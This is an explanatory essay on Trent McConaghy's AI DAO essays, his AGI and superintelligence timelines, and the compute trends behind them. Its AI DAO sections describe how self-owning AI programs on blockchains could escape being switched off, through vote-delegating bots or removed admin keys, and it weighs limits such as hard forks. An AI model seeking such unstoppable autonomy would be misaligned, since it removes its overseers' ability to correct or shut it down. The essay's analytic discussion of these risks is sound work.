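# Trent McConaghy on when superintelligence will arrive and how fast it will outpace humans

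## Who is Trent McConaghy, and what did his AI DAO essays warn of?

Trent McConaghy is a Canadian AI researcher and entrepreneur. He worked in AI for nearly twenty years, much of that time on software for designing computer chips, before he turned to blockchains, the shared ledgers that Bitcoin and other digital currencies run on. He later founded Ocean Protocol, a network for trading data. In 2016 he warned that AI programs would soon hold their own money and that nobody would be able to switch them off. More recently he has argued that AI far beyond human ability is years away, not decades, and that people should link their brains to computers to keep pace with it, a proposal he calls bci/acc.

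### From chip design to blockchains

McConaghy found his first book on AI when he was about ten. He began his career doing AI research at Canada's Department of National Defence, according to *Trent McConaghy*, a conference biography from Rise of AI. In 1999 he and some friends started Analog Design Automation (ADA), which applied AI to circuit design. The chip-software firm Synopsys bought ADA around 2004.

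His next company, Solido Design Automation, made software that estimated how often manufacturing variation would cause a circuit to fail. No two transistors leave a factory exactly alike, and for a part that a chip repeats millions of times, even one failure in a billion can matter. The software used Monte Carlo sampling, which means it drew random variations and calculated how many of them failed. In a 2019 interview, published as The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 13*, McConaghy recalled that it drew a million samples a second on a single processor core. At that speed, a billion samples take about seventeen minutes. Siemens later bought the company.

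The transcript is rough, and neither man revised it. Rutt had also invested in ADA and served as its non-executive chairman, so the two were old colleagues, and Rutt presses McConaghy harder on engineering than on his predictions.

Around 2013 McConaghy became interested in what blockchains could do besides move money. His first project, ascribe, let digital artists register their work and sell limited editions of it. It ran on Bitcoin, which by his account could handle only about ten transactions a second, so his team built BigchainDB, a faster database jointly controlled by a few dozen operators. His next project, Ocean Protocol, aims to let AI developers use other people's data, if possible by sending the computation to the data so that the owner never has to hand it over. Ocean joined two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and SingularityNET, in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance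 in 2024, and the Ocean Protocol Foundation announced its withdrawal in October 2025.

### His terms

McConaghy counts a program as narrow AI if it can do a task that only a human could previously do, such as circuit design. His slide deck *bci/acc* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do all such tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that does them all far better than a human. In February 2024 he put the margin at ten, a hundred or a thousand times, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, which is unrevised. He compared it to the gap between people and ants, which illustrates the claim but provides no way to measure it.

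Writers on AI generally call the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond humans "takeoff", and its speed is how long the transition takes. McConaghy defines both ends of this transition in his slides, but not the word "takeoff". He uses "brain-computer interface" (BCI) to mean a device that lets people control a computer by thinking, and he expects later versions to write signals to the brain as well as read them.

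### An AI with a wallet

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is an organisation whose rules run as software on a blockchain and control its money. Variant, a venture capital firm, quotes a 2014 definition by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Buterin described DAOs as having "automation at the center, humans at the edges", meaning that they exist on the internet and run themselves but hire people for the jobs they cannot do.

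The rules take the form of smart contracts, which are programs that a blockchain executes. A smart contract runs on many machines whose owners need not know one another, so no single owner can shut it down as they could an ordinary website. It can also hold currency and pay it out without anyone's signature.

In a series of essays in 2016, including *AI DAOs, and Three Paths to Get There*, McConaghy asked what would happen if an AI took over a DAO's decisions, and described the result as an AI that owns itself. *The Future of DAOs is Powered by AI*, an article by Aragon, which makes software for DAOs, quotes his view that AI gets "its missing link: resources", and the DAO gets the ability to make its own decisions. An AI agent that gets rich in the video game Minecraft changes nothing outside the game, but the same agent with a wallet on a public blockchain can buy computing power and pay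 people.

McConaghy described three designs for an AI DAO. In the one he thought easiest, AI works at the edges of the DAO, replacing the token holders who vote on how to spend its money. His example was The DAO, an investment fund that had raised about $150 million on Ethereum that spring. A holder could hand over voting rights to a script that simply approved every proposal. A slightly better script might vote at random, and the next might score each proposal on a few weighted features and approve those above a threshold. A neural network could come later. If every holder did this, he wrote, AI would manage the whole $150 million and nobody could turn it off. Holders had practical reasons to do it, since they were busy and votes often failed for lack of a quorum, while bots would always vote. This is the most persuasive part of the essays, because it shows how people could lose control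 by delegating a chore, without anyone intending harm or making a technical breakthrough.

Another design puts the AI at the centre, inside the contract that controls the treasury. The AI takes in information, updates its internal state, acts, and repeats the cycle for as long as it can cover its costs. Aragon describes a more restricted version in which the AI may trade only below a set sum and larger trades go to a vote. Members can also revoke the AI's permission, which gives them the off switch whose absence worried McConaghy.

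The remaining design is a swarm, in which many simple agents produce complex behaviour together, as ants do. In Aragon's example, one agent checks currency prices while others make trades, look for better returns and write proposals, so that together they act as an asset manager.

### ArtDAO

McConaghy's worked example was a program he called ArtDAO. It generates an image using a neural network or genetic programming (a method that evolves programs by mutation and selection). It records a timestamped claim to the image on a blockchain through ascribe, his own company's service, and issues multiple editions, as a printmaker would. It then offers them for sale on an online marketplace. Each buyer pays cryptocurrency into ArtDAO's own account and receives the rights to display and resell the work. Then the program makes another image.

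The program pays no human owner, so its balance grows whenever the editions sell for more than it spends on computing, storage and transaction fees. McConaghy thought this would soon bother the tax authorities, since it is hard to tax an entity with no owner and no legal existence. He guessed that governments might recognise AIs as persons, able to hold copyrights and pay taxes, just to collect the money. The same method would work for logos, music or film.

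He also gave a more elaborate version, closer to The DAO. Investors fund ArtDAO through a sale of shares. Outsiders then propose image-making algorithms. For each proposal, the program opens a prediction market where traders bet on how much ArtDAO would earn with that algorithm over the next two months. The program chooses the algorithm with the highest forecast, and other outsiders run it for a fee, under a scheme that checks their work. If the money runs out, ArtDAO "dies" until someone funds it again. The program needs hardly any intelligence of its own because it relies on the traders' judgement.

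### Does the warning need a date for superintelligence?

McConaghy wrote in 2016 that AI and decentralisation would collide "soon", and that the first AI billionaire was coming. The abstract of a 2017 talk, PyVideo's *Blockchains for Artificial Intelligence*, predicts only the first AI millionaires. The ArtDAO recipe and the three designs don't depend on when superintelligence arrives. The essays can be read as urgent without a date, since a script that votes yes to everything could have controlled a share of The DAO in 2016.

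Bitcoin is the best evidence for this reading. Oxford Law Blogs (2018) observed that Bitcoin is unintelligent yet moves billions of dollars across the world with no person, bank or government in charge. McConaghy made much the same point to Rutt in 2019. He called Bitcoin a DAO and DAOs a new form of life, an idea he credited to the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. He added that Bitcoin is hard to kill because people worldwide keep copies of it running.

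It is less clear whether an AI DAO would be equally hard to shut down. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO's code and drained about a third of its money. The next month, most of the people who ran Ethereum adopted a new version of the ledger that put the money back. This kind of change, called a hard fork, could also shut down an AI DAO if enough people agreed to it. They agreed in 2016 because a great deal of money was at stake, which would also be true of a troublesome AI DAO with billions of dollars.

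Running an art generator on Ethereum would have cost too much, so McConaghy suggested that ArtDAO rent computing from Amazon's cloud service or a decentralised rival, and sell its art through a site such as Shopify or a decentralised equivalent. Wherever ArtDAO used a conventional service, the company running it could close ArtDAO's account, which could leave money on the blockchain with no working program to spend it. In the 2019 interview, McConaghy said that running a neural network of any real size directly on a blockchain was not very feasible. Mafrur (2025) reviewed the leading AI-token projects and found that many still relied heavily on computing done elsewhere and had little intelligence on the chain itself.

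That reading holds for part of McConaghy's warning. A very simple program can own money, and if its developers give up every means of changing it, stopping it takes a collective effort. But a script that approves everything will lose its money. To amass great wealth and use it as it likes, an AI has to compete well against humans in business. How soon that happens depends on AI capability, to which blockchains contribute little.

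By 2024 McConaghy had reversed the argument. In the essays, people build a decentralised program and therefore cannot stop it. In the later slides, the AI's intelligence leads to its decentralisation: "It's smart, so it's decentralized, so you can't unplug." This version does require superintelligence, or something close to it, and so depends on when that will arrive.

### From warning to promise

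In between, he was more optimistic in his June 2018 essay *Nature 2.0: The Cradle of Civilization Gets an Upgrade*, which BIEN, the Basic Income Earth Network, summarised. He defined a DAO as "autonomous code that can own stuff" and applied the idea to the physical world, where self-driving cars, roads, wind farms and energy grids could own themselves. He returned to the art-selling program and argued that existing technology could build it and existing law could give it rights. His new proposal was that self-owning machines would pay their profits into a fund, and everyone who could offer some proof of being human would draw an equal income from it.

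This is an attractive use for a machine without an owner, but ArtDAO keeps everything it earns. Whether a self-owning taxi shares its profits depends on what its last human programmer wrote before giving up control. A taxi that kept its profits could buy more taxis, and over time it might crowd out those that shared theirs.

McConaghy told Rutt in 2019 that AI on a decentralised network changes the rules for dealing with AI, because such programs can be agents in their own right, own things and accumulate more. He also thought DAOs might be the next kind of corporation, a way to pool capital without needing a legal structure. He gave no date for AGI or superintelligence, only timescales for blockchains, which he expected to overcome their speed and cost problems within two or three years.

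At the time of the interview, three of five keyholders had to sign before anyone could change most of Ocean's software. McConaghy planned to loosen this control gradually as the code stabilized, then remove the keys, after which only a hard fork could change the system. He saw this as creating a public utility, like a road. Applied to an AI, the same procedure would produce what he had warned about three years earlier.

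### What has become of programs that earn money

The closest thing to a working ArtDAO is Botto, which the German artist Mario Klingemann conceived in 2021. Botto generates images, an online community votes on them, and each week's winner is auctioned. The community has more than 28,000 members, about 5,000 of them active, according to the Missouri television station KQ2. Part of the proceeds goes to participants and part to a treasury that covers Botto's running costs. Fortune (2025) reported that the votes also train the algorithm, so it drifts towards its audience's taste, and that members receive money according to how much they have staked in the organisation.

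The Art Newspaper (2025) called Botto "semi-autonomous", which seems right. Botto earns enough to support itself, as ArtDAO was meant to, but people choose what it sells and take a share of the money.

DAOs have meanwhile lost much of their appeal. Fortune (2026) described founders and investors souring on them, partly because a few large holders often decide the votes. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a chapter on DAO governance, lists low participation, which McConaghy's voting bots were supposed to fix, among DAOs' problems. It also counts weaker human oversight among the dangers of bringing in AI.

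## How soon does he expect AGI and superintelligence?

McConaghy gave timelines for AGI and superintelligence in two 2024 interviews with Jim Rutt. The Jim Rutt Show released the first on 7 February, when McConaghy had just published an essay proposing bci/acc. In the essay, he put superintelligence three to ten years away, and he repeated that range several times in the interview. He returned to the show on 1 October with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel for *EP 260 Ben Goertzel and Trent McConaghy on a Crypto Merger* (2024). Rutt asked both guests when they expected AGI. McConaghy said three to six years, and later added that ASI would follow one to three years after AGI.

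Counting from the release dates, his forecasts come out as follows.

| Date | What he forecast | Range | Calendar years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | ASI (once, AGI followed by ASI) | 3 to 10 years | early 2027 to early 2034 |
| October 2024 | AGI | 3 to 6 years | late 2027 to late 2030 |
| October 2024 | AGI, by his "linear" reasoning | 6 or 10 years | late 2030 or late 2034 |
| October 2024 | ASI, 1 to 3 years after AGI | 4 to 9 years | late 2028 to late 2033 |

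The last range is calculated from McConaghy's estimates; he did not state it himself. Its low end adds the shortest wait for AGI to the shortest wait between AGI and ASI, and its high end adds the longest waits. Both transcripts are rough, so a single odd phrase is weak evidence. But he gave each of the main ranges more than once, so the numbers are probably right.

### Superintelligence before AGI?

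In February, McConaghy's range for the arrival of ASI began in early 2027. By October, the earliest date he expected AGI was about eight months after the start of that range. These forecasts contradict each other under his own definitions, because ASI does everything AGI does, only far better, so it cannot arrive first.

He may have changed his mind in between, but if he had grown more cautious, he would presumably have moved both ends of the range later. His earliest date for ASI moved from early 2027 to late 2028, while his latest moved slightly earlier, from early 2034 to late 2033. He also sounded no less impressed in October, when he had new reasons to expect speed and none to expect delay.

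Loose wording is a better explanation for the numbers. Near the end of the February interview, according to The Jim Rutt Show's transcript, he applied the three to ten years to AGI and then ASI. If he meant three years to AGI and ten to ASI, the October figures match almost exactly, with AGI in three years at the soonest and ASI in nine at the latest. The remaining gap of eight months arises because he said "three years" both times without subtracting the time that had passed. He seems to think in years from the present rather than in dates, which is normal in conversation but makes his forecasts awkward to check later.

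In October he also said that superintelligence might not need to pass through AGI at all, because human intelligence is one small point in a vast space of possible minds (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 260*). He gave the example of a system that models the weather over every square kilometre of the planet, which would be far beyond any present AI and quite harmless. He said there was a chance that something like this would come first, though he didn't know if it was a good chance. He admitted that such a system would be narrow in some ways, and it wouldn't meet the definition in his slides, which requires ASI to excel at all tasks. If it does count as ASI, early 2027 is a much easier date to defend, and the prospect is much less frightening.

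### What the dates rest on

In February McConaghy based his timeline on the people he talked to, what he read, and the demand for chips. He said that Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, had sold out for the foreseeable future, and that Meta was buying 350,000 of its top chip. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was raising money for a competitor to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips. By October McConaghy was also citing Nvidia's announcements of computing that was fifty times more efficient, and Microsoft's and Amazon's moves into nuclear power. He argued that large sums were going into AI because there was so much money to be made.

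These are sensible things to watch, but they are not independent. Companies buy chips partly because their leaders believe AGI is close. Those beliefs also influence what people in the field write and tell each other, yet McConaghy counts the purchases, the reading and the conversations as separate signs. Spending is some evidence in its own right, since it pays for the computing power that he expects will let silicon surpass the brain, but chip orders can't show how many years that will take.

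With his "linear" mind, which he also called rational and logical, McConaghy thought AGI would take six or ten years. With his "exponential" mind, he looked at the money and saw a chance that scale alone would be enough. He settled on three to six years. That range excludes the ten years his linear estimate allowed, and its early end depends on scale alone being enough, which he described only as a chance.

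As further evidence, McConaghy recalled in February that AI researchers talking over beers twenty years earlier had put superintelligence twenty years away. Now, he said, the twenty years were up and it was happening. But he was recalling casual conversation, not a written forecast, and people also say "twenty years away" about things too distant to plan for. Taken literally, the guess was wrong, because it pointed to about 2024, when McConaghy still put superintelligence three to ten years away.

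In these interviews, he did not put a probability on his ranges or offer a model that others could rerun with different assumptions. "Three to ten years" could therefore be the span in which he was nearly certain that ASI would arrive, or just the span he found most likely. If ASI came in 2036, that would count heavily against his forecast only if he meant the first.

### Rutt and Goertzel

Rutt was the sceptic on both programmes. In February he suspected that ASI was more than ten years away, after early 2034, but said he could be wrong because he knew some very smart people who believed AGI was imminent. By October his doubts were about AGI. He thought ASI would follow it quickly, but that true generality might be harder to reach than his guests supposed.

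Rutt used driving as his example. He said a sixteen-year-old of below-average intelligence learns to drive in a week and is fairly good after a year and perhaps a thousand miles. Car and software companies had spent tens of billions of dollars and run hundreds of billions of simulated miles, yet their cars still needed someone in a back office to step in every few minutes. His point was about how much experience a machine needs to learn something, so cars that drive better but need just as much experience would not answer it.

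McConaghy replied with an example from his years in chip design, where his tools had matched the accuracy of a billion random samples with 10,000 simulations. The software built a model from a few samples, used it to choose the most informative next ones, and repeated the cycle. He expected the same method to reduce AI's need for data. This is a good answer about efficiency, but a circuit simulator gives a reliable result for any input the software tries, and an AI learning to do everything people do may not always have a source of such results.

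Goertzel saw the cars differently. He said that safety rules out the free experimentation from which a general intelligence would learn fastest, and that driving might turn out to need general intelligence anyway. He conceded that only building AGI would refute Rutt for certain.

Goertzel agreed with McConaghy's estimate of three to six years. He thought one or two years didn't fit the companies' product plans, and that it would take ten or fifteen only if there were some strange obstacle, such as a world war or a discovery that intelligence depends on quantum mechanics. If he had to bet, he would choose 2029, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted by extrapolating trends in technological progress. He thought his own project, OpenCog, could get there in two years, though he noted that things often take longer than he expects.

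The agreement between Goertzel and McConaghy on the same range is only weak evidence for it, even though both are experienced researchers and had not discussed it beforehand. Both relied on the same trends in computing power and investment. They also meant slightly different things by AGI. Goertzel meant a system that can leap beyond its programming and knowledge about as well as people can, whereas McConaghy meant AI that is at least passable at whatever people are passable at. The interview was prompted by the merger of their projects' digital tokens into one named after artificial superintelligence, and a belief that AGI was near could only help such a token. Rutt disclosed that he held both of the original tokens, but he still had doubts.

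### After October 2024

The October forecast appears to be the last to which McConaghy attached years. AI Podcast Picks' *Decentralised compute and merging with AI* dates his two-hour interview with the podcast Audio Tokens to 4 August 2025. The podcast's show notes open with a warning that humans will not be number one on Earth "for much longer", but that phrase is the host's and gives no number of years.

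In three undated slide decks, McConaghy says that superintelligence "is coming" but names no year. He probably made two of them, *bci/acc* and *A solarpunk future from today's AI, blockchain, and brain technologies*, in late 2023 or the first weeks of 2024. Both list Apple's Vision Pro headset, which went on sale in early 2024, under "Early 2024" and the other gadgets under "Now". The Foresight Institute's profile of him supports this dating, since it includes a 2023 talk with a very similar "solarpunk" title. The third deck, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, is later because it lists the headset under "Now".

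### How his ranges look in late 2026

When McConaghy gave his ranges, Rutt could treat them as bold. By November 2026, several forecasters had moved their predictions to dates as early as McConaghy's or earlier.

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, its members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best ones without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

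Neither milestone quite matches McConaghy's definition of AGI or ASI. A superhuman researcher falls short of his AGI because it does only one job. AI that beats top experts at almost everything exceeds his AGI, unless AGI must also do manual work, but it need not be ten or a thousand times smarter, as he requires of ASI. His window for AGI opens in October 2027, so the group was in effect giving roughly even odds that AGI would arrive before then or within the following three months. One of the simple models that Lifland and colleagues consulted predicts superintelligence in about a year, provided AI can keep improving its own software without more chips. That would be late 2027, which is inside McConaghy's February range but about a year earlier than his October one.

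The group's reasoning is far easier to inspect than his. The forecasters started with an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They then extended several trends, including researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up and the share of research tasks that AI performs. Most of these simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When the forecasters ran their full model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027.

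Using a model did not keep the forecast steady. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely moved and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR's report overturned those timelines. Even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of so much acceleration by November below 4%. The forecasters published the new forecast in a hurry and warned that it might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

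Nine days after the group's November update, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, because AI was speeding up research and could start a runaway loop. McConaghy's February range for ASI starts in 2027, but his October range starts in late 2028.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored AI forecasts against the previous eighteen months of progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly only a little too optimistic. McConaghy's "exponential" mind resembles the company leaders', so this is some evidence for it over his "linear" mind. However, eighteen months of progress doesn't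 settle how much further there is to go.

As of early December 2026, none of McConaghy's windows has opened. The early end of each will be wrong only if the technology arrives before it. That has not happened so far, and the AI Futures Project still places even the automated researcher in the future. His February bound for ASI expires in about two months and will very probably hold. The late ends, 2030 for AGI and 2033 or 2034 for ASI, can't be judged for years, and neither can Rutt's guess of more than ten years. The early bound for AGI is most at risk, and will prove too cautious if AI that can do everything people do exists before October 2027.

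## Why does he think silicon will outpace the brain, and how fast?

McConaghy bases his dates on an argument about hardware, which he set out most fully in the February 2024 interview. He says intelligence can run on any suitable substrate (the physical material that does the computing), and brain tissue is just one example. A human brain has about 20 petaFLOPS of computing power (20,000 trillion arithmetic operations a second), and that will not change. Silicon chips improve exponentially, and companies keep paying for more of them. He concludes that machines will pass people and keep improving until they are a thousand times smarter, when people will matter to them about as much as ants matter to people.

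Few people who work on AI would dispute the premise that intelligence can run on silicon as well as in a brain. McConaghy objects to the word "artificial" because he regards intelligence on silicon as no less real than intelligence in what he calls "meat". His argument depends only on what a silicon machine can do, not on whether it could be conscious, which some philosophers doubt.

### The silicon Midas touch

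McConaghy told Rutt that everything silicon touches goes exponential. He calls this the "silicon Midas touch" and credits the idea to Kurzweil. It depends on Moore's law, under which the area of a transistor halves every 18 months to two years, so a chip of the same size holds twice as many. In *A Person of Compute*, the American programmer George Hotz (geohot, 2023) listed a 2016 Nvidia gaming card at 11.3 trillion operations a second and a 2022 card at 82.6 trillion. Speed therefore doubled about every two years, though Hotz noted that the later card "cheated a bit" by drawing far more power.

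In October 2024 McConaghy suggested that the cause is a loop in which AI helps engineers design chips, and better chips run better AI. He had spent years writing such design software, and examples of the loop are now easy to find. Burt (2026) reported in *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* that Nvidia was using its Vera processor to run the simulation and checking software for its future chips, including Vera's successor, due in 2028. In early tests Vera ran that software 1.5 times as fast as a rival AMD system.

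But a loop does not necessarily speed up. Nvidia's Tim Costa told journalists that traditional design methods could no longer keep pace with the complexity of new chips, according to Burt. The industry may therefore need AI just to keep improving at its old rate. McConaghy's own account supports this reading, since he said AI had been central to fifty years of Moore's law. If so, the historical rate already includes AI's contribution.

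The Midas touch is also too strong as a general rule. Cars have contained chips for decades and have not become exponentially faster. Computing itself grows exponentially, and so does whatever depends mainly on it. AI depends mainly on computing, so the exaggeration does little to weaken his argument here. It matters more for his plan to attach a silicon co-processor to the brain.

### What technology wants

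To explain why people keep building more chips, McConaghy borrowed a phrase from Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, whose 2010 book *What Technology Wants* argues that technology evolves much as living things do and has tendencies of its own. McConaghy asked Rutt to imagine that AGI wants more computing power and is already acting to get it. As evidence, he cited the rush for Nvidia's chips, Google's decision to build its own, and a $500 billion, twenty-year South Korean commitment with Samsung, according to The Jim Rutt Show's transcript.

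Taken literally, this puts the effect before the cause, since an AGI can't order chips before it exists. A more modest version doesn't require the technology to want anything. Neural networks run well on graphics chips, so companies that use them get better products and buy more graphics chips. Chipmakers then design the next generation around neural networks, and approaches to AI that need different hardware get less funding, so demand acts as a selection pressure. In his slides, McConaghy describes this more simply as market forces driving up AI's computing power.

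Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of computing to produce them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series from a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with that spending growing fourfold a year. Selection pressure of this kind lasts only while someone can pay for it, and three more years at that pace would take Anthropic's spending from about $40 billion a year to about $2.5 trillion, roughly the size of Italy's economy.

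Some people welcome the outcome of the evolutionary process that McConaghy says is producing AI. According to him, Google's co-founder Larry Page sees superintelligent machines as simply the next phase of humanity. McConaghy, who worked on evolutionary algorithms for a long time, thinks this "could very well happen", but he refuses to accept it because he is human and wants to stick around. He hopes that some of the minds of a hundred years from now will at least have a human history behind them.

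He presents this as a preference, and it is consistent with his theory, because a theory of which designs spread doesn't establish which ones deserve to. In practice, though, if selection is as strong as he says, wanting a role in the future won't secure one, and humans will have to compete for it.

### One person of compute

The 20 petaFLOPS figure comes from a post by George Hotz (geohot), where he defines it as one "person of compute". It equals 64 Nvidia A100 chips, which fill a rack that draws about 30 kilowatts, while a brain draws about 20 watts. Hotz offered the number as a handy unit and did not derive it from neuroscience. McConaghy compared it to horsepower but treats it as a measurement.

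Hotz's figure of twenty petaFLOPS is a respectable guess. In a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the best-known attempt to estimate the brain's computing power, Joseph Carlsmith judged that one petaFLOPS was more likely than not enough to match a brain's performance, given the right software. He treated anything from 0.01 to 100 petaFLOPS as reasonable, and Hotz's figure falls towards the top of that range. Errors of this size also matter less when growth is exponential. If computing power doubles every nine months and the right figure is one petaFLOPS instead of twenty, machines reach it about three years sooner.

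Meta's own figures support McConaghy's example of its chips. Meta (2024) planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of that year. Each performs about one petaFLOPS, so together they amount to 17,500 persons of compute. Counting its other chips, Meta expected the equivalent of nearly 600,000 H100s, or about 30,000 persons. McConaghy's claim that systems with a hundred humans' worth of computing already existed was, if anything, conservative, since each of the two 24,000-chip clusters Meta described comes to about 1,200 persons.

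He was much more wrong when he said that chips had reached the human level ten years earlier, around 2014. The 2016 card on Hotz's list provides about 1/1,770 of a person, and even an H100 only a twentieth. The claim would be true of 2014's fastest supercomputer, China's Tianhe-2, which ran at about 34 petaFLOPS and filled a hall. For a single chip, it is nearly true only if we use the very bottom of Carlsmith's range, which the 2016 card just reaches.

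McConaghy also described the contest as one person of processing power against 10 million. Ten million persons of compute would take about 200 million H100s. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates for Nvidia's and Google's chips add up to the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s over 2022 and 2023, or just under 80,000 persons. His figure was therefore more than a hundred times too high when he spoke.

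The claim may soon become true. By January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, or 750,000 persons of compute, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that rate it would pass 10 million persons in early 2028. Electricity supply could slow this growth. The January 2026 chips needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, and 10 million persons of compute would need around 130 gigawatts unless chips became more efficient.

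Even then, the comparison would be lopsided, because it sets one of about eight billion human brains against every AI chip on Earth.

### Rutt on parallelism

Rutt thought the brain still had one large advantage, which was that its roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, all work at once. Engineers had been slower than he expected to build computers that spread processing and memory over a large area in the same way.

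McConaghy replied that this was already happening, because graphics chips do huge numbers of calculations in parallel and customers were buying all that Nvidia could make. Rutt objected that the chips offer only a narrow kind of parallelism, which happens to suit neural networks. McConaghy answered that if every processor were connected to every other, the complexity would explode, so a large system needs hierarchy and a building block that it can repeat. He cited Jeff Hawkins's book *A Thousand Brains*, which describes the human cortex as one small circuit copied over and over, and said he sees graphics chips as the AI equivalent of the cortex.

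Rutt's numbers don't much strengthen the case for the brain. He put the average firing rate at once a second, so 100 trillion synapses produce 100 trillion events a second. If each event counts as one operation, that is a tenth of a petaFLOPS, or 1/200 of Hotz's 20-petaFLOPS unit. To match that unit, each event would have to count as 200 operations, which is possible but hasn't been shown.

He was right, though, that counting operations leaves something out, because a chip can't use its full speed while it waits for data from memory or another chip. Li (2026) gives this as the reason for a new index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, which includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

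### A thousand times smarter than what?

McConaghy's ant comparison is about indifference more than hostility. If ants asked people to make themselves stupider so that the two could be equals, he said, people would tell them to go away. He argues that nobody can guarantee superintelligent machines would respect human rights, and allows that the chance might be 10% or 90%.

The ant analogy doesn't fit his thousandfold figure, however. An ant has roughly 250,000 neurons and a person about 86 billion, more than 300,000 times as many. A thousandfold gap is closer to the one between people and mice, which geohot puts at 400 times, though that could still be dangerous for humans.

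A more serious problem is that intelligence has no scale on which "a thousand times" means anything. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. McConaghy gets around this by speaking of "compute slash intelligence", as though they were the same quantity. If they were, Meta's 17,500 persons of compute would have given it AGI in 2024. He also knows that more data brings diminishing returns. In October he recalled learning from Google's research that ten times as much data cuts an AI's errors by a factor of two or four. By that rule, a thousand times as much data would cut them by a factor of 8 to 64.

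His claim does make sense if it refers to speed or numbers. Once a program can do everything a person can, a thousand times the computing power could run a thousand copies of it. If the work could be split up efficiently, the same power could instead run one copy a thousand times faster, and that copy would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Neither is quite a mind as far above ours as ours is above an ant's, but either would be hard to compete with. Both scenarios require someone to build AGI first, so they support his view of what happens after AGI better than his view of when it will arrive.

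### How long would a thousandfold rise take?

A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings, which would take 15 to 20 years under Moore's law. The faster rates reflect purchases as well as engineering. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, measured the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. Their figure covers new supply, not all the chips already running, and it rises when companies buy more chips even if the chips are no better. Epoch AI notes that this growth has slowed to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, from roughly sixfold in 2023.

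The capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, has grown faster. Li (2026) combined chip sales with the new performance index to calculate the increase reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Raw arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold over the same year, so much of the difference comes from chips better suited to the work. Both figures cover a single year, which is a short basis for a trend.

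| What is growing | Rate | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip (Moore's law) | doubles every 18 to 24 months | 5 to 7 years | 15 to 20 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | doubles every 9 months | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| Largest single AI data centre | doubles every 7 months | 1.9 years | 5.8 years |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold a year | 1.5 years | 4.5 years |
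| Computing used to train the leading language models | 5-fold a year | 1.4 years | 4.3 years |
| McConaghy's figure for computing and algorithms together | 10-fold a year | 1 year | 3 years |

The data-centre rate, which Epoch AI traces back to August 2024, is perhaps the most relevant to a single very large AI, since the other rates add up chips spread across many owners or measure only training effort. Hardware growth alone would therefore produce a thousandfold takeoff in four to twenty years. A faster takeoff would need better algorithms or AI that improves AI.

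### From AGI to superintelligence

In October 2024 McConaghy explained why he expected superintelligence one to three years after AGI, according to The Jim Rutt Show's transcript. He said AI's capacity had grown about tenfold a year for the previous five to seven years. Hardware and data contributed roughly half of that growth, and better algorithms the rest. He applied a rule of thumb from the technology business that a product ten times better than the last one feels like a different kind of thing. By that rule, AI with ten times the capacity of AGI might count as superintelligence after one year, and AI with a thousand times the capacity certainly would after three.

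Tenfold a year is a fair estimate of past growth. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so better algorithms need only have doubled the effect of that computing each year to reach tenfold. It also finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Future growth at the tenfold rate is doubtful because much of the fivefold growth came from higher spending, which can't keep rising that fast for long unless AGI itself earns the money.

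McConaghy talks about AI and silicon catalysing each other, but his estimate left out AGI's own contribution and extended the trend that human researchers had produced. Goertzel focused on that contribution. He said a human-level AGI could work as a scientist, mathematician or hardware engineer, and could make itself significantly superhuman through better software alone. New chips and factories might take a couple of years more. He expected the whole transition from human-level AGI to superintelligence to take "months to years", unless the AGI chose to go slower. He had never believed Kurzweil's sixteen-year gap, from 2029 to 2045.

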